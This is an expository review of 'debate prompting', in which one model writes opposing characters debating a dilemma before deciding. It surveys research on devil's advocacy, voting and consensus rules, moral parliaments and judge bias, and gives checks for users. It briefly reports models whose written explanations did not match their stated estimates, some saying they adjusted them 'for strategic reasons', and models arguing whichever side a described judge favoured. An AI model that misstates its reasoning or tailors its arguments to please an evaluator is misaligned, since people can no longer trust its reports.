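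Negotiation practice may teach a model something that single-voice training doesn't. But Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't test the parts of their method separately, so the gain could come from the dilemmas, the opposed characters or the exchange. They also acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. The scoring encourages such compromise, because both sides get nothing if Ines holds out on a point of principle until time runs out.

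One of their examples shows the risk. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One character values confidentiality and the other values justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, which satisfies both values. But this recommendation doesn't settle what the therapist should do if the client refuses, which is when the two values conflict.

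The scores also involve a value judgement, because they measure "collective agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A character trained this way has learned to seek agreements that promote this goal, so it isn't a neutral advocate.

### Adding debate to ordinary reasoning

Anantaprayoon and colleagues switched off Qwen3's chain of thought during both training and testing, so their results don't show what negotiation adds to a model that is reasoning normally. *The Cost of Consensus* includes a small test with reasoning switched on. Ten copies of Qwen3-8B answered questions and then revised their answers after reading one another's. On one task with 100 questions, a single copy scored 85% using an average of 1,473 tokens, and the debate scored 90% using 21,472, nearly 15 times as many.

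The reasoning model changed its answers only 2.2% to 6.1% of the time, compared with 42% to 90% for non-reasoning models of similar size. When so few answers change, c and h in the earlier formula must both be low, so debate can do little to help or harm. The model may have already considered the objections, or it may have ignored them. On another task, the share of questions that at least one copy got right fell from 75% to 73% during debate, a difference of two questions, and stayed at 75% when the copies revised alone.

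*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* also compared single-model methods with multi-agent ones, including an adversarial debate. It found the same relationship between cost and accuracy when thinking was switched off and when models could choose whether to think. Both studies used separate model calls and gave the debaters no values.

A search found no 2026 tests that compared debate prompts or opposed characters with ordinary reasoning in the same current reasoning model. Unlike older models, a reasoning model usually writes a chain of thought before its visible reply, and it may choose a verdict there. Ines and Walter would then act out a decision that the model had already made. A tester could compare three conditions: ordinary reasoning, ordinary reasoning with as many tokens as a debate, and a prompt that asks the model to hold the debate before it forms a view. Where the chain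 of thought is readable, the tester should also check how often the model mentions the supplier's interests in its ordinary reasoning, because Ines would add little if it nearly always does.

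## Whether the simulated debate affects the decision

Debate prompting works as intended only if the characters really disagree, so that the transcript contains a serious case for each option, and the transcript influences the verdict. Either condition can fail on its own. The characters might argue fiercely, but the model might ignore their argument when it decides. Or they might agree from the start, and the transcript could then push the model further towards an option that no character questioned.

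### Assigned disagreement among people

The characters in a debate prompt disagree because the user told them to. Human groups sometimes assign disagreement too, by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the option the group favours. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with people who really held the minority view. She describes the first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. All of them favoured a low sum.

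The researchers had written the other members' messages in advance. In one condition everyone agreed. In the other two, one member argued for a high award, using the same words in both. Participants learned either that this was the member's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it. Afterwards they listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the position they already held. Real dissent also changed more attitudes, according to the study's abstract, which the blog post *Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?* quotes.

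Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps if a devil's advocate believes what she is arguing. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed possible solutions. They either didn't know the advocate's real view, knew it was the opposite of the position the experimenter had assigned her, or knew it was the same. None of the three advocates made a significant difference to the number or quality of solutions, even the one known to believe her position. A real dissenter with the same script led people to propose more solutions, and more creative ones.

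Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. In a study of 201 employees and managers, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) similarly found that putting people with different preferences in the same group of three reduced this tendency more than using a devil's advocate did.

By these standards, every character in a debate prompt is a devil's advocate. But Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because nobody can persuade a role-player to change position. In the invoice prompt, a character can change position, as Walter does. It also isn't clear that a model discounts an argument because the speaker is fictional, since Gemma gave far too much weight to a fictitious adviser in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. The human results are a reason to doubt the value of assigned dissent,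 but their cause may not apply to a model.

Nemeth also makes an exception for a more demanding exercise. In Schlitz's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment firm whose staff choose a stock and then spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong. She thinks this is about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. She doesn't cite an experiment on it, but the exercise is closer to debate prompting than listening to someone else argue the opposing case is, because the model also writes that case itself.

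### Writing both sides alone

In *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, Zavala and Kuhn (2017) tested a human version of the technique. Sixty undergraduates read a list of a city's problems, such as teen crime and unemployment, and six or seven promises from each of two candidates for mayor. Half wrote a dialogue in which two television commentators argued about which candidate was better. The other half wrote an essay on the candidates' merits. Everyone then wrote a two-minute television speech for the candidate they preferred.

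| Measure | Dialogue group | Essay group |
|---|---|---|
| Students whose dialogue or essay compared the candidates across several issues | 25 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Average number of separate points in the speech | 3.17 | 2.93 |
| Average references to the city's problems in the speech | 2.07 | 1.23 |
| Average references to proposed actions in the speech | 3.53 | 2.27 |
| Students who made an unsupported claim in the speech | 20% | 60% |

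The two groups' speeches made about the same number of points, so the dialogue group didn't do better just by writing more. Zavala and Kuhn also report that the odds of mentioning a proposed action were 25.76 times higher in the dialogue group. This figure exaggerates the difference because it measures mentions of actions relative to unsupported statements, which the dialogue group hardly ever made. The dialogue group mentioned about 1.6 times as many actions as the other group.

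The students also read two historians' conflicting accounts of a fictitious war and explained why they differed. Eight students in the essay group, but none in the dialogue group, mostly treated knowledge as facts that are certain. Zavala and Kuhn didn't test the students beforehand, so they can't be sure that the dialogue changed anyone's thinking. They also acknowledge that the novelty of the task may have made it more engaging. Only the dialogue group had to write "the most well argued debate you can construct", which could explain part of the benefit. The study measured how well students argued for their candidate but didn't report whether writing a dialogue changed which candidate they preferred.

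A model that decides after a debate also has the finished text as input, which is more like watching a debate than writing one. In *Enriching Thinking Through Discourse* (Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner, 2024), 70 adults watched two actors with opposing views on what to do about people who came to the United States illegally as children. Half saw the actors debate, and the other half saw each actor present nearly the same ideas separately. Those who watched the debate then gave richer explanations of their own views than those who watched the separate presentations. Additional participants saw no video and only answered questions about their own position, and their justifications became simpler.

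These results support having characters answer each other instead of giving separate statements. But the actors in the debate also acknowledged points of agreement and looked for a solution, so viewers saw an example of how to combine the two positions. A debate between characters who never concede anything might not have the same effect.

### A wargame with hardly any argument

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They then had language models simulate teams playing the same game, with one model writing an entire discussion before choosing.

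The players acted as senior officials advising the US president. In the first move, small Chinese vessels are harassing an American carrier group near Taiwan, and a commander wants to use a new AI defence system. The team has to recommend when the American ships may fire and how much control the system should have. In the second move, the system has fired on the vessels and caused heavy Chinese casualties, and the team has to choose a response. The two moves offered 21 possible actions, from diplomacy to invasion, and teams could select several. Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best choice, and made eight versions of it by varying the system's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction.

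The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now long out of date. For each game, one model read the briefing and a description of six players, then wrote their conversation and the team's choices. For each combination of model and prompt, ten simulated teams played all eight versions, making 80 games. In the main comparison with people, the conversations were about 1,050 words per move.

This is close to debate prompting, but the descriptions gave the players' backgrounds, such as age, gender and professional experience, instead of their values. The prompt also asked the model to predict how a human team would behave, so the aim wasn't to reach a better decision.

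The models' choices overlapped considerably with those of the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But in the simulated debates, players made short statements, rarely disagreed and seldom responded to the previous speaker except to agree. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". In one GPT-3.5 example, the first speaker proposes holding fire unless fired upon and letting a human control the AI system's firing. Four others agree in turn, and the chair announces a consensus.

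Players did sometimes disagree about the AI system. In a GPT-4 example, one officer wants to let it fire automatically, and the next speaker warns that this could cause an accidental escalation. The officer never answers, and the group moves on. It didn't help to stress in the prompt that players had to reach agreement through discussion. But in Liang and colleagues' experiments, copies of a model disagreed almost every time when the prompt assigned them opposing sides and told them to disagree. Asking for discussion may therefore not be enough unless the characters also have a reason to disagree.

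GPT-4's discussions were better than GPT-3.5's, and Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to reduce the problem. Zohny's hospital panels, which used the later model o3, produced split votes and specific objections. But Zohny also used a separate model call for each speaker and gave the characters explicit ethical positions, so the newer model may not be the only reason for the improvement.

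### Pacifists, sociopaths and the president's orders

Changing the players' backgrounds made no significant difference to the choices. Lamparth and colleagues then described everyone on a team as either a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", and again found no significant difference in either move for any of the three models. With 80 games on each side, they could have missed differences of up to roughly 15 percentage points in how often teams chose a given action, but one would expect a much larger gap between pacifists and sociopaths.

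The models did respond to other parts of the prompt. The briefing normally included three priorities from the president: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Including these priorities made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often. The official roles and the president's orders may have affected the models' decisions more than the players' personalities did.

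A debate prompt could fail in the same way. If it first describes Ines as honest and then gives a page of instructions on how the firm's accountants protect the owner, Ines may talk like any other accountant at the firm. A user can check for this by reading her lines in the transcript. The verdict alone wouldn't reveal it, because it could be the same whether she lost the argument or never made her case.

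### What the length of the conversation reveals

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether the models' choices were already determined before the simulated conversation, with the conversation then written to match. They varied the length of the conversation in steps of about 350 words, starting with no conversation. They measured aggressiveness by subtracting the number of de-escalating actions from the number of aggressive ones and adjusting for the total number of actions.

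Simulating a conversation made the models' choices more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams, but GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than people as the conversations got longer. All three models also chose more actions, which took them further from human behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues concluded that the conversations did not appear to be post-hoc reasoning for choices already made.

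The test shows that the debate affected at least some of the model's choices. If the debate had no effect, the model would choose each option at the same rate whatever its length, but the rates changed with length. This doesn't show that the arguments were responsible, because a longer debate mentions more options, and the model may simply choose one that was mentioned.

That could also explain some of the aggressiveness. Lamparth and colleagues classed 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering intelligence and preserving the status quo. Only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalating. A team that added actions almost at random would mostly add aggressive ones. Its aggressiveness score could then rise even if nobody had argued for a tougher response, depending on how the score was adjusted for the number of actions.

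A simulated debate can change a model's decision without improving it. The game has no correct answer, and a choice that resembles the experts' isn't necessarily wise. If a model's choices change after 1,000 words of agreement, the transcript has affected the decision even though no character challenged the first proposal.

The model's decision can also differ from the outcome of the debate it simulated. In one GPT-3.5 game, the chair ended by suggesting AI targeting with human control of firing, combined with full human control. The model instead chose full human control and holding fire unless fired upon, which two players had supported earlier. A clear decision rule makes such a mismatch easier to spot.

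### Arguing for what the model already believes

Even if the characters disagree, the model may write a better case for one of them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* with four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken. They asked each model 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each, and took its most common response as its belief. They kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently when the wording changed.

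Different models then debated these questions in separate calls, taking three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winner. All four models won more often when they argued for what they already believed. Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare single arguments a model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5 tended to prefer the arguments against the model's belief, rating them clearer and more relevant. These arguments also attacked the other side more.

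Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more effort and often leads to more elaborate stories, but they doubt whether this applies to models. Another possibility is that the judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs. A debater arguing for its own belief would then often be arguing for the judge's too, and could win with weaker arguments.

The judge's verdicts fit this explanation. Each question had 12 debates in which the speakers took turns and 12 in which they wrote simultaneously. Haiku judged each simultaneous debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped the second time. It chose the same side about 85% of the time in both formats, although the debaters and their arguments changed. If this figure is the share of verdicts for the more common side, random verdicts would have given about 60%. Some sides may simply have been easier to defend, but Carro and colleagues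 think the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part.

In debate prompting, the same model writes the speeches and decides, so its beliefs can affect the verdict twice. A model that leans towards reporting the invoice might give Ines more convincing arguments and then also find them more convincing. Its verdict would then depend on a transcript that mostly repeats its initial view. Rating each speech separately might not reveal the problem, since GPT-5 preferred the arguments that models wrote against their own beliefs.

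When Carro and colleagues described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model's belief, the model often chose to argue the judge's side. Models rarely argued against their beliefs when they were given no description of the judge. A debate prompt should therefore not reveal which option the user prefers, as this could affect both characters' arguments.

### Both sides expect to win

To have a character make concessions, the model has to recognise when that character is losing. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested this with ten models that are now old. In each of 60 policy debates, two models exchanged arguments over three rounds. After each speech, each model privately estimated its own chance of winning from 0 to 100.

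Since only one side can win, the estimates should average 50. They averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 by the end, so the two debaters' chances added up to about 167%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with an estimate of at least 75. The problem remained when a model debated an identical copy of itself:

| Debate | After opening speech | After final speech |
|---|---|---|
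| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters estimated their chances of winning at about 65% on average, although their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

A debater can expect to win with a bad case, so a high estimate doesn't mean the model believes its position. These debaters were also competing, whereas Ines and Walter have instructions to concede when an objection succeeds. Still, if an assigned role makes a model overlook the other side's strengths, the characters may keep repeating their positions until the debate ends. As one remedy, Prasad and Nguyen had each side also consider why its opponent could win, and confidence then rose by only about 3 points over the debate,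 from 67.0% to 70.1%. A debate prompt could similarly have Walter state Ines's best argument before he replies.

### Trying to change a neutral copy's mind

Researchers can measure the effect of a debate's arguments by testing a third model that takes no part in the debate. *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2024) used three copies of the same model. One copy rated its agreement with a statement from −10 to 10. The other two then argued for and against it in four speeches, and the first copy read the debate and rated the statement again. Most statements came from the Political Compass, a questionnaire about political views. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now out of date.

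Rennard and colleagues also ran unfair debates, in which the copy defending the first copy's original opinion had to argue badly and stammer. These generally moved the rating more than fair debates did. Fair debates often strengthened the original leaning, especially when it was moderate, but when the model leaned strongly one way, some changed its opinion.

Models give slightly different ratings when asked the same question repeatedly, so some change would occur even without a debate. In 11 of 14 set-ups, which varied the model and the language, the average change after a fair debate was larger than the standard deviation of repeated answers. This rough comparison suggests that the debates usually had some effect. The average change ranged from 0.28 to 8.82 points, so one model's result is little help in predicting another's.

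Twenty people also rated statements before and after reading debates. Their opinions generally changed less than the models' did, and none changed their rating on abortion by even one point. The debates changed their opinions more on misinformation and on nonsense, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A debate can make unfaithful reasoning hard to notice, because a transcript with a serious case for each side contains reasons for either decision. If the model decides to report the invoice, it could have done so because Ines spoke last, or because it had settled on reporting before the debate began, but a reader will probably credit her argument about the hidden debt.

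Prasad and Nguyen compared the models' private explanations with the estimates they gave. Fewer than half of the explanations contained a number to compare. Among those that did, the number differed from the estimate in 9.4% of cases when different models debated. The share rose to 20.4% when identical copies could see each other's estimates, and some models wrote that they had adjusted theirs for strategic reasons.

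These mismatches show that a model's explanation can't always be trusted. Even when the numbers match, the explanation may not be reliable, because the model wrote both the explanation and the estimate, and they could agree without either reflecting how it reached its answer. A better test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes, as Lamparth and colleagues did with the length of the conversation.

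### Three checks a user can run

A user can test a debate prompt in a similar way without access to the model's internals. It helps to run the original prompt several times first, because the verdict may vary between identical runs.

**Swapping which character speaks last** can show whether speaking order affects the decision. In debates where speakers took turns, Carro and colleagues found that the second debater won more often than chance in all but one pairing of models. For the invoice, a user could run the prompt 20 times with Ines speaking last and 20 times with Walter speaking last. If the model recommends reporting 16 times when Ines speaks last and 6 times when Walter does, the order has a strong effect. With so few runs, a gap of less than about 30 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

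For this test, the model should write new debates, because rearranging the speeches in an existing transcript would leave characters replying to points that nobody had made yet.

A user can **cut the transcript short** by taking one finished debate and asking for a verdict after no speeches, after the first, after the second, and so on. If tₖ is the transcript up to speech k, this measures how P(v | c, tₖ) changes as k increases. Suppose the model recommends reporting the invoice in 5 of 10 samples with no transcript, 3 after Walter's opening, 8 after Ines's reply and 10 after Walter's concession. The debate has then changed the decision, and most of the change came with Ines's reply. This method is more precise than comparing separate conversations of different lengths, because the speeches before each cut stay the same.

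Where the debate is cut short also determines who spoke last, so it is best to compare cuts made after the same character has spoken. If the verdict never changes, the debate may only rationalise a decision the model had already made, or the case may be so clear that any sensible debate would lead to the same answer. A reasoning model may also work out the missing arguments before answering, which would hide the effect of removing them.

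**The user can give the transcript to a fresh copy of the model.** This means starting a new conversation, pasting in the case and the speeches, and asking for a verdict. The pasted text should omit the original verdict and anything that announces it, such as the paragraph about telling the owner this morning. The new copy can't read private reasoning from the first conversation. It may also be less likely to stick to the characters' claims, since Gemma gave up an answer more readily when the answer was attributed to another model.

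A second fresh copy should decide from the case alone, to show what the model would have chosen without a debate. If the original verdict was to report the invoice, the results could suggest the following:

| Fresh copy with the case only | Fresh copy with the case and the speeches | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Report now | The speeches changed the decision |
| Report now | Report now | The debate may have made no difference |
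| Stay silent | Stay silent | Something outside the speeches led to the original verdict |
| Report now | Stay silent | The speeches favour silence, and the original verdict went against them |

Each copy should answer several times, since a single answer could be due to chance. If the speeches seem to have changed the decision, the user can delete Ines's point about the hidden debt and Walter's concession to it, then ask again. If the verdict stays the same, it probably depended on something else in the transcript.

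## Turning the debate into a decision

The same characters debating the same case can reach different verdicts depending on whether the prompt calls for a vote, a judge's ruling or a compromise. A vote favours the option with the most supporters, however weak their preferences. A judge favours the argument it finds more convincing, which may only be the better written one or the one it already agreed with. A compromise rule favours proposals that every character can accept, but it gives a stubborn character a reason to hold out.

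### Letting the characters vote

A vote is easy to count, and the result shows who disagreed. But if each character has one vote, the count doesn't reflect how much each of them cares. Suppose the invoice debate had a third character, Petra, who mildly prefers silence because a report means extra paperwork. She and Walter would outvote Ines, even if honesty mattered far more to Ines than the paperwork did to Petra.

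One character's vote can also influence the next. When one call writes the whole debate, the model has Ines's vote in its input when it writes Walter's. Zohny's characters could vote in secret because each had its own model call. A user can still keep the votes secret by giving the finished transcript to a separate call for each character and asking only for that character's vote.

Some characters may be too agreeable to choose one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared seven decision rules in debates between three copies of Llama 3, an outdated model. Under approval voting, which lets a voter support any number of answers, 59% of cases ended without a decision because the copies often voted for every answer. Another rule gave each copy 25 points to divide among the answers. Points let a character show how strongly it prefers an answer, but in a single choice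 between two options, a character gains nothing by giving points to the one it likes less.

### The moral parliament

Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. In 2006, Nick Bostrom suggested a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence, or degree of belief, in it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed the idea. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose new options before they vote, and the person follows the result.

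If the option with the most votes wins, a majority of delegates who represent the same theory can ignore the rest. Newberry and Ord therefore favour proportional-chances voting, in which an option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes.

Suppose that a user gives Walter's values a weight of 0.6 and Ines's a weight of 0.4. Walter wants to stay silent, and Ines wants to report the error and pay at once. As a compromise, they could report it and ask for sixty days to pay. They value the outcomes as follows:

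| Outcome | Value to Walter | Value to Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 | 0 |
| Report and pay at once | 0 | 1 |
| Report and ask for sixty days | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under majority rule, Walter refuses the compromise, because his 60% of the votes guarantees him an outcome worth 1. Under proportional chances, if both vote for their own option, Walter expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 and Ines expects 0.4. The compromise is worth 0.8 to each, so both should accept it.

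More generally, a character with weight w should accept a compromise it values at more than w. If Walter's weight were 0.9, he would refuse this one. A small minority therefore has some bargaining power, but it has to offer the majority nearly everything the majority wants.

A real lottery could pick an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins. The delegates must believe in the lottery, or the majority would stop bargaining. The model that writes the characters reads the whole debate prompt, so the user would have to describe only the lottery in the prompt and count the votes separately.

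Newberry and Ord use a dinner order to show how much the rule matters. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and she divides her credence among four theories:

| Theory | Credence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine or curry |

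If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she eats the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

A parliament's decisions can also contradict one another. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A user who ran a separate debate on each pair could find that every option loses to another. Putting all three options in one debate is safer, but Newberry and Ord point out that bundling more and more choices eventually makes the decision unmanageable.

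### Making a bargain hold

Either Walter or Ines can gain by breaking their bargain. If Ines votes for the compromise and Walter goes back to voting for silence, Walter's expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. The table gives the expected values for each combination of votes, with Walter's first.

| | Ines votes for the compromise | Ines votes for her own option |
|---|---|---|
| Walter votes for the compromise | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.48, 0.88 |
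| Walter votes for his own option | 0.92, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.40 |

Each delegate gets more by voting for their own option, whatever the other does. But if both do this, they end up worse off than under the compromise. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the delegates escape it only if they keep their promises.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, solve the problem with conditional commitments. In their method, MaxParC, a voter who rates an option at 40 approves of it only if fewer than 40% of all voters don't approve of it. The method works out who approves of what, draws one ballot at random, and picks the most widely approved option on that ballot.

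If Walter has 60 delegates who rate the compromise at 40, and Ines has 40 who rate it at 60, all of them approve of it and it wins for certain. If Walter's delegates lower their rating to 0, they no longer approve, and neither do Ines's, because 60% of voters are now against it. The decision then goes back to a lottery between the two original options. Walter's expected value from the lottery is only 0.6, so he has no reason to break the bargain.

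This protection for minorities lowers average voter satisfaction. Heitzig and Simmons simulated over 2.5 million group decisions and scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for their least preferred option to 100% for their favourite. Satisfaction averaged about 61% under MaxParC, compared with 67% under most of the majority methods.

With two characters, a debate prompt can get the same effect by stating in one sentence that the compromise wins if both accept it, and that a weighted draw decides otherwise. But the calculation assumes that the characters pursue their own interests. A model might have Walter accept the compromise even under majority rule, because a reconciliation makes a natural ending to the scene. The rule can affect his choice only if the model works out how a person in his position would bargain.

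### Automated Parliaments

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, turned the moral parliament into a design for language models. Each delegate represents a theory and consists of three models: a generator that writes answers, a modifier that rewrites other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores how well an answer fits the theory, from 0 to 1. A decision has four steps:

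1. Each generator answers the question.
2. Each answer goes round the other delegates, whose modifiers rewrite it in turn.
3. Every evaluator scores every finished answer.
4. The answer with the highest total, Σ wⱼsⱼ, wins. Here wⱼ is the weight of theory j and sⱼ is the score from its evaluator.

In one illustration, castaways have to share a limited supply of food. The deontologist proposes equal shares. The utilitarian changes this to shares based on each person's stated calorie needs, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody may lie about those needs. The three delegates edit one another's answers but do not argue, so this isn't debate prompting.

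The last step adds up weighted scores, a method that Newberry and Ord associate with a rival to the moral parliament, so any compromise has to come from the rewriting. Ouwerx and colleagues planned to train each modifier to score well with both its own evaluator and the others. It would also get a bonus for producing the leading answer, but only if its own evaluator rated that answer highly enough. This condition is meant to stop a modifier from departing from its theory to get higher scores from the other evaluators.

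Ouwerx and colleagues had little time and tested only the evaluators. They gave long-outdated versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, along with people's scores of each answer for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The models then scored 20 new answers on each theory. For comparison, each model also gave each new answer a single overall score without having seen the examples. The total squared error was 35% lower for Claude, 72% lower for Bard and 64% lower for ChatGPT when the models had the examples and scored each theory separately.

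The comparison was unfair to the single score, because one number can't match several different human scores. One test answer said that lying is wrong even when it seems to hurt nobody, and the human scores for it were 1, 0.1 and 0.8. The best possible single score, 0.63, would still add about 0.45 to the error. The experiment shows that models can imitate scores for particular theories after seeing examples, but not that a parliament makes better decisions.

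Ouwerx and colleagues also describe ways the rewriting can fail. A modifier that can only add text might call the previous answer immoral and recommend its own favourite, while one that can change anything might delete the answer and start again. Some answers also can't be repaired. If a theory forbids all killing, no added sentence can make sacrificing one life to save five permissible under that theory. They also expect automated parliaments to share the problem of circular preferences.

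### Requiring agreement

Multi-agent debates often end when the agents agree. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), for example, had pairs of different models debate everyday dilemmas for up to four rounds. Ending on agreement encourages agents to make proposals that serve several interests, like a report with sixty days to pay, but it also encourages them to give in.

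Carro and colleagues measured this pressure in their October 2026 study of human and model judges. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, read a debate about a factual claim and then discussed it, each with instructions to start from either a true or a false belief about the general topic. Of the copies that were in the minority after reading the debate, 25.1% changed their answer during an ordinary discussion and 53.8% when the panel had to reach a consensus. For copies in the majority, the figures were 8.2% and 5.1%. Requiring consensus reduced the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

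In panels of three identical copies, 25.8% of minority copies that started from the true belief gave up the right answer, while 17.7% of those that started from the false belief adopted it. The right answer did better in panels that mixed different models and personas. All the characters in a debate prompt come from one model, so they may be more like the panels of identical copies.

Whether consensus works better than voting may depend on the model. In *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model played legal experts and decided whether Japanese statutes supported a statement. The table shows average accuracy over three sets of questions.

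| Model | One direct answer | Consensus | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |

Voting did better with the two smaller models and consensus with the two larger ones. The study's explanation is that small models tend to accept the first or dominant view uncritically. But the gaps are only two to four points, and in several cases that is similar to the variation between repeated runs. The strongest model did slightly better without any debate.

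A character can also refuse to agree. Heitzig and Simmons point out that people who prefer the status quo can block a consensus indefinitely. If the group falls back on a majority vote, the majority can get its way by waiting for that vote. In *L-MAD*, panels that failed to reach unanimity could fall back on a 66% threshold, which two of three agents meet.

In the invoice case, the outcome could depend entirely on the fallback. If nobody reports the error when the characters fail to agree, Walter can get what he wants by rejecting every offer. Using a weighted draw as the fallback removes this advantage.

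### Letting a judge decide

A judge can settle a deadlock and, unlike a vote count, can weigh the arguments. In debate prompting, the judge is usually the same model that wrote the debate, now speaking as itself, so it may favour the answer it would have given without the debate. Being given the role of judge may also make a model more likely to take sides.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested this with about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recordings. Each question had two possible positions. Five models, all now out of date, handled the questions in several ways:

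- When answering, the model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- When comparing statements, it read a short case for each position and could pick one or declare a tie.
- When judging a debate, it read three rounds of argument between two other copies of itself and could again declare a tie. It judged each debate twice, with the order of the sides swapped.

The table shows how often three of the models stayed neutral.

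| Questions and model | Answering | Comparing statements | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial issues, GPT-4o | 94.0% | 18.3% | 28.0% |
| Controversial issues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90.0% | 1.3% | 11.0% |
| Controversial issues, Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Moral dilemmas, GPT-4o | 83.7% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Moral dilemmas, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.5% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Moral dilemmas, Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 0.8% | 4.7% |

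The models took sides much more often as judges. The wording of the task may explain this better than the debate itself, which doesn't seem to be the main cause, since on controversial issues all three models were more neutral after a debate than after two short statements. The models had to compare the statements on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so they could consider a question debatable and still find one text better. A debate prompt should therefore require the judge to say what the firm ought to do rather than who argued better.

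Radharapu and colleagues also had the models judge debates between other models. The rate of ties depended mostly on the judge and hardly on the debaters. They conclude that judges keep their initial stance whatever the debaters say. But the rate of ties is weak evidence for this, since a judge could declare ties equally often in two sets of debates and still pick different winners.

The order of the speeches can affect a judge too, because nobody answers the last speaker in a debate prompt. A user could ask for closing statements in separate calls, so that neither character reads the other's, and then show them to the judge in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, it is safer to treat the case as undecided. With more than two characters, the speaking order can reverse in the second round, which gives everyone the same average position. Carro and colleagues reversed the order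 this way in their judges' discussions.

### People and weaker models as judges

A person can also be the judge. Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people, using 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The models in the table did the same without assigned beliefs.

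| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

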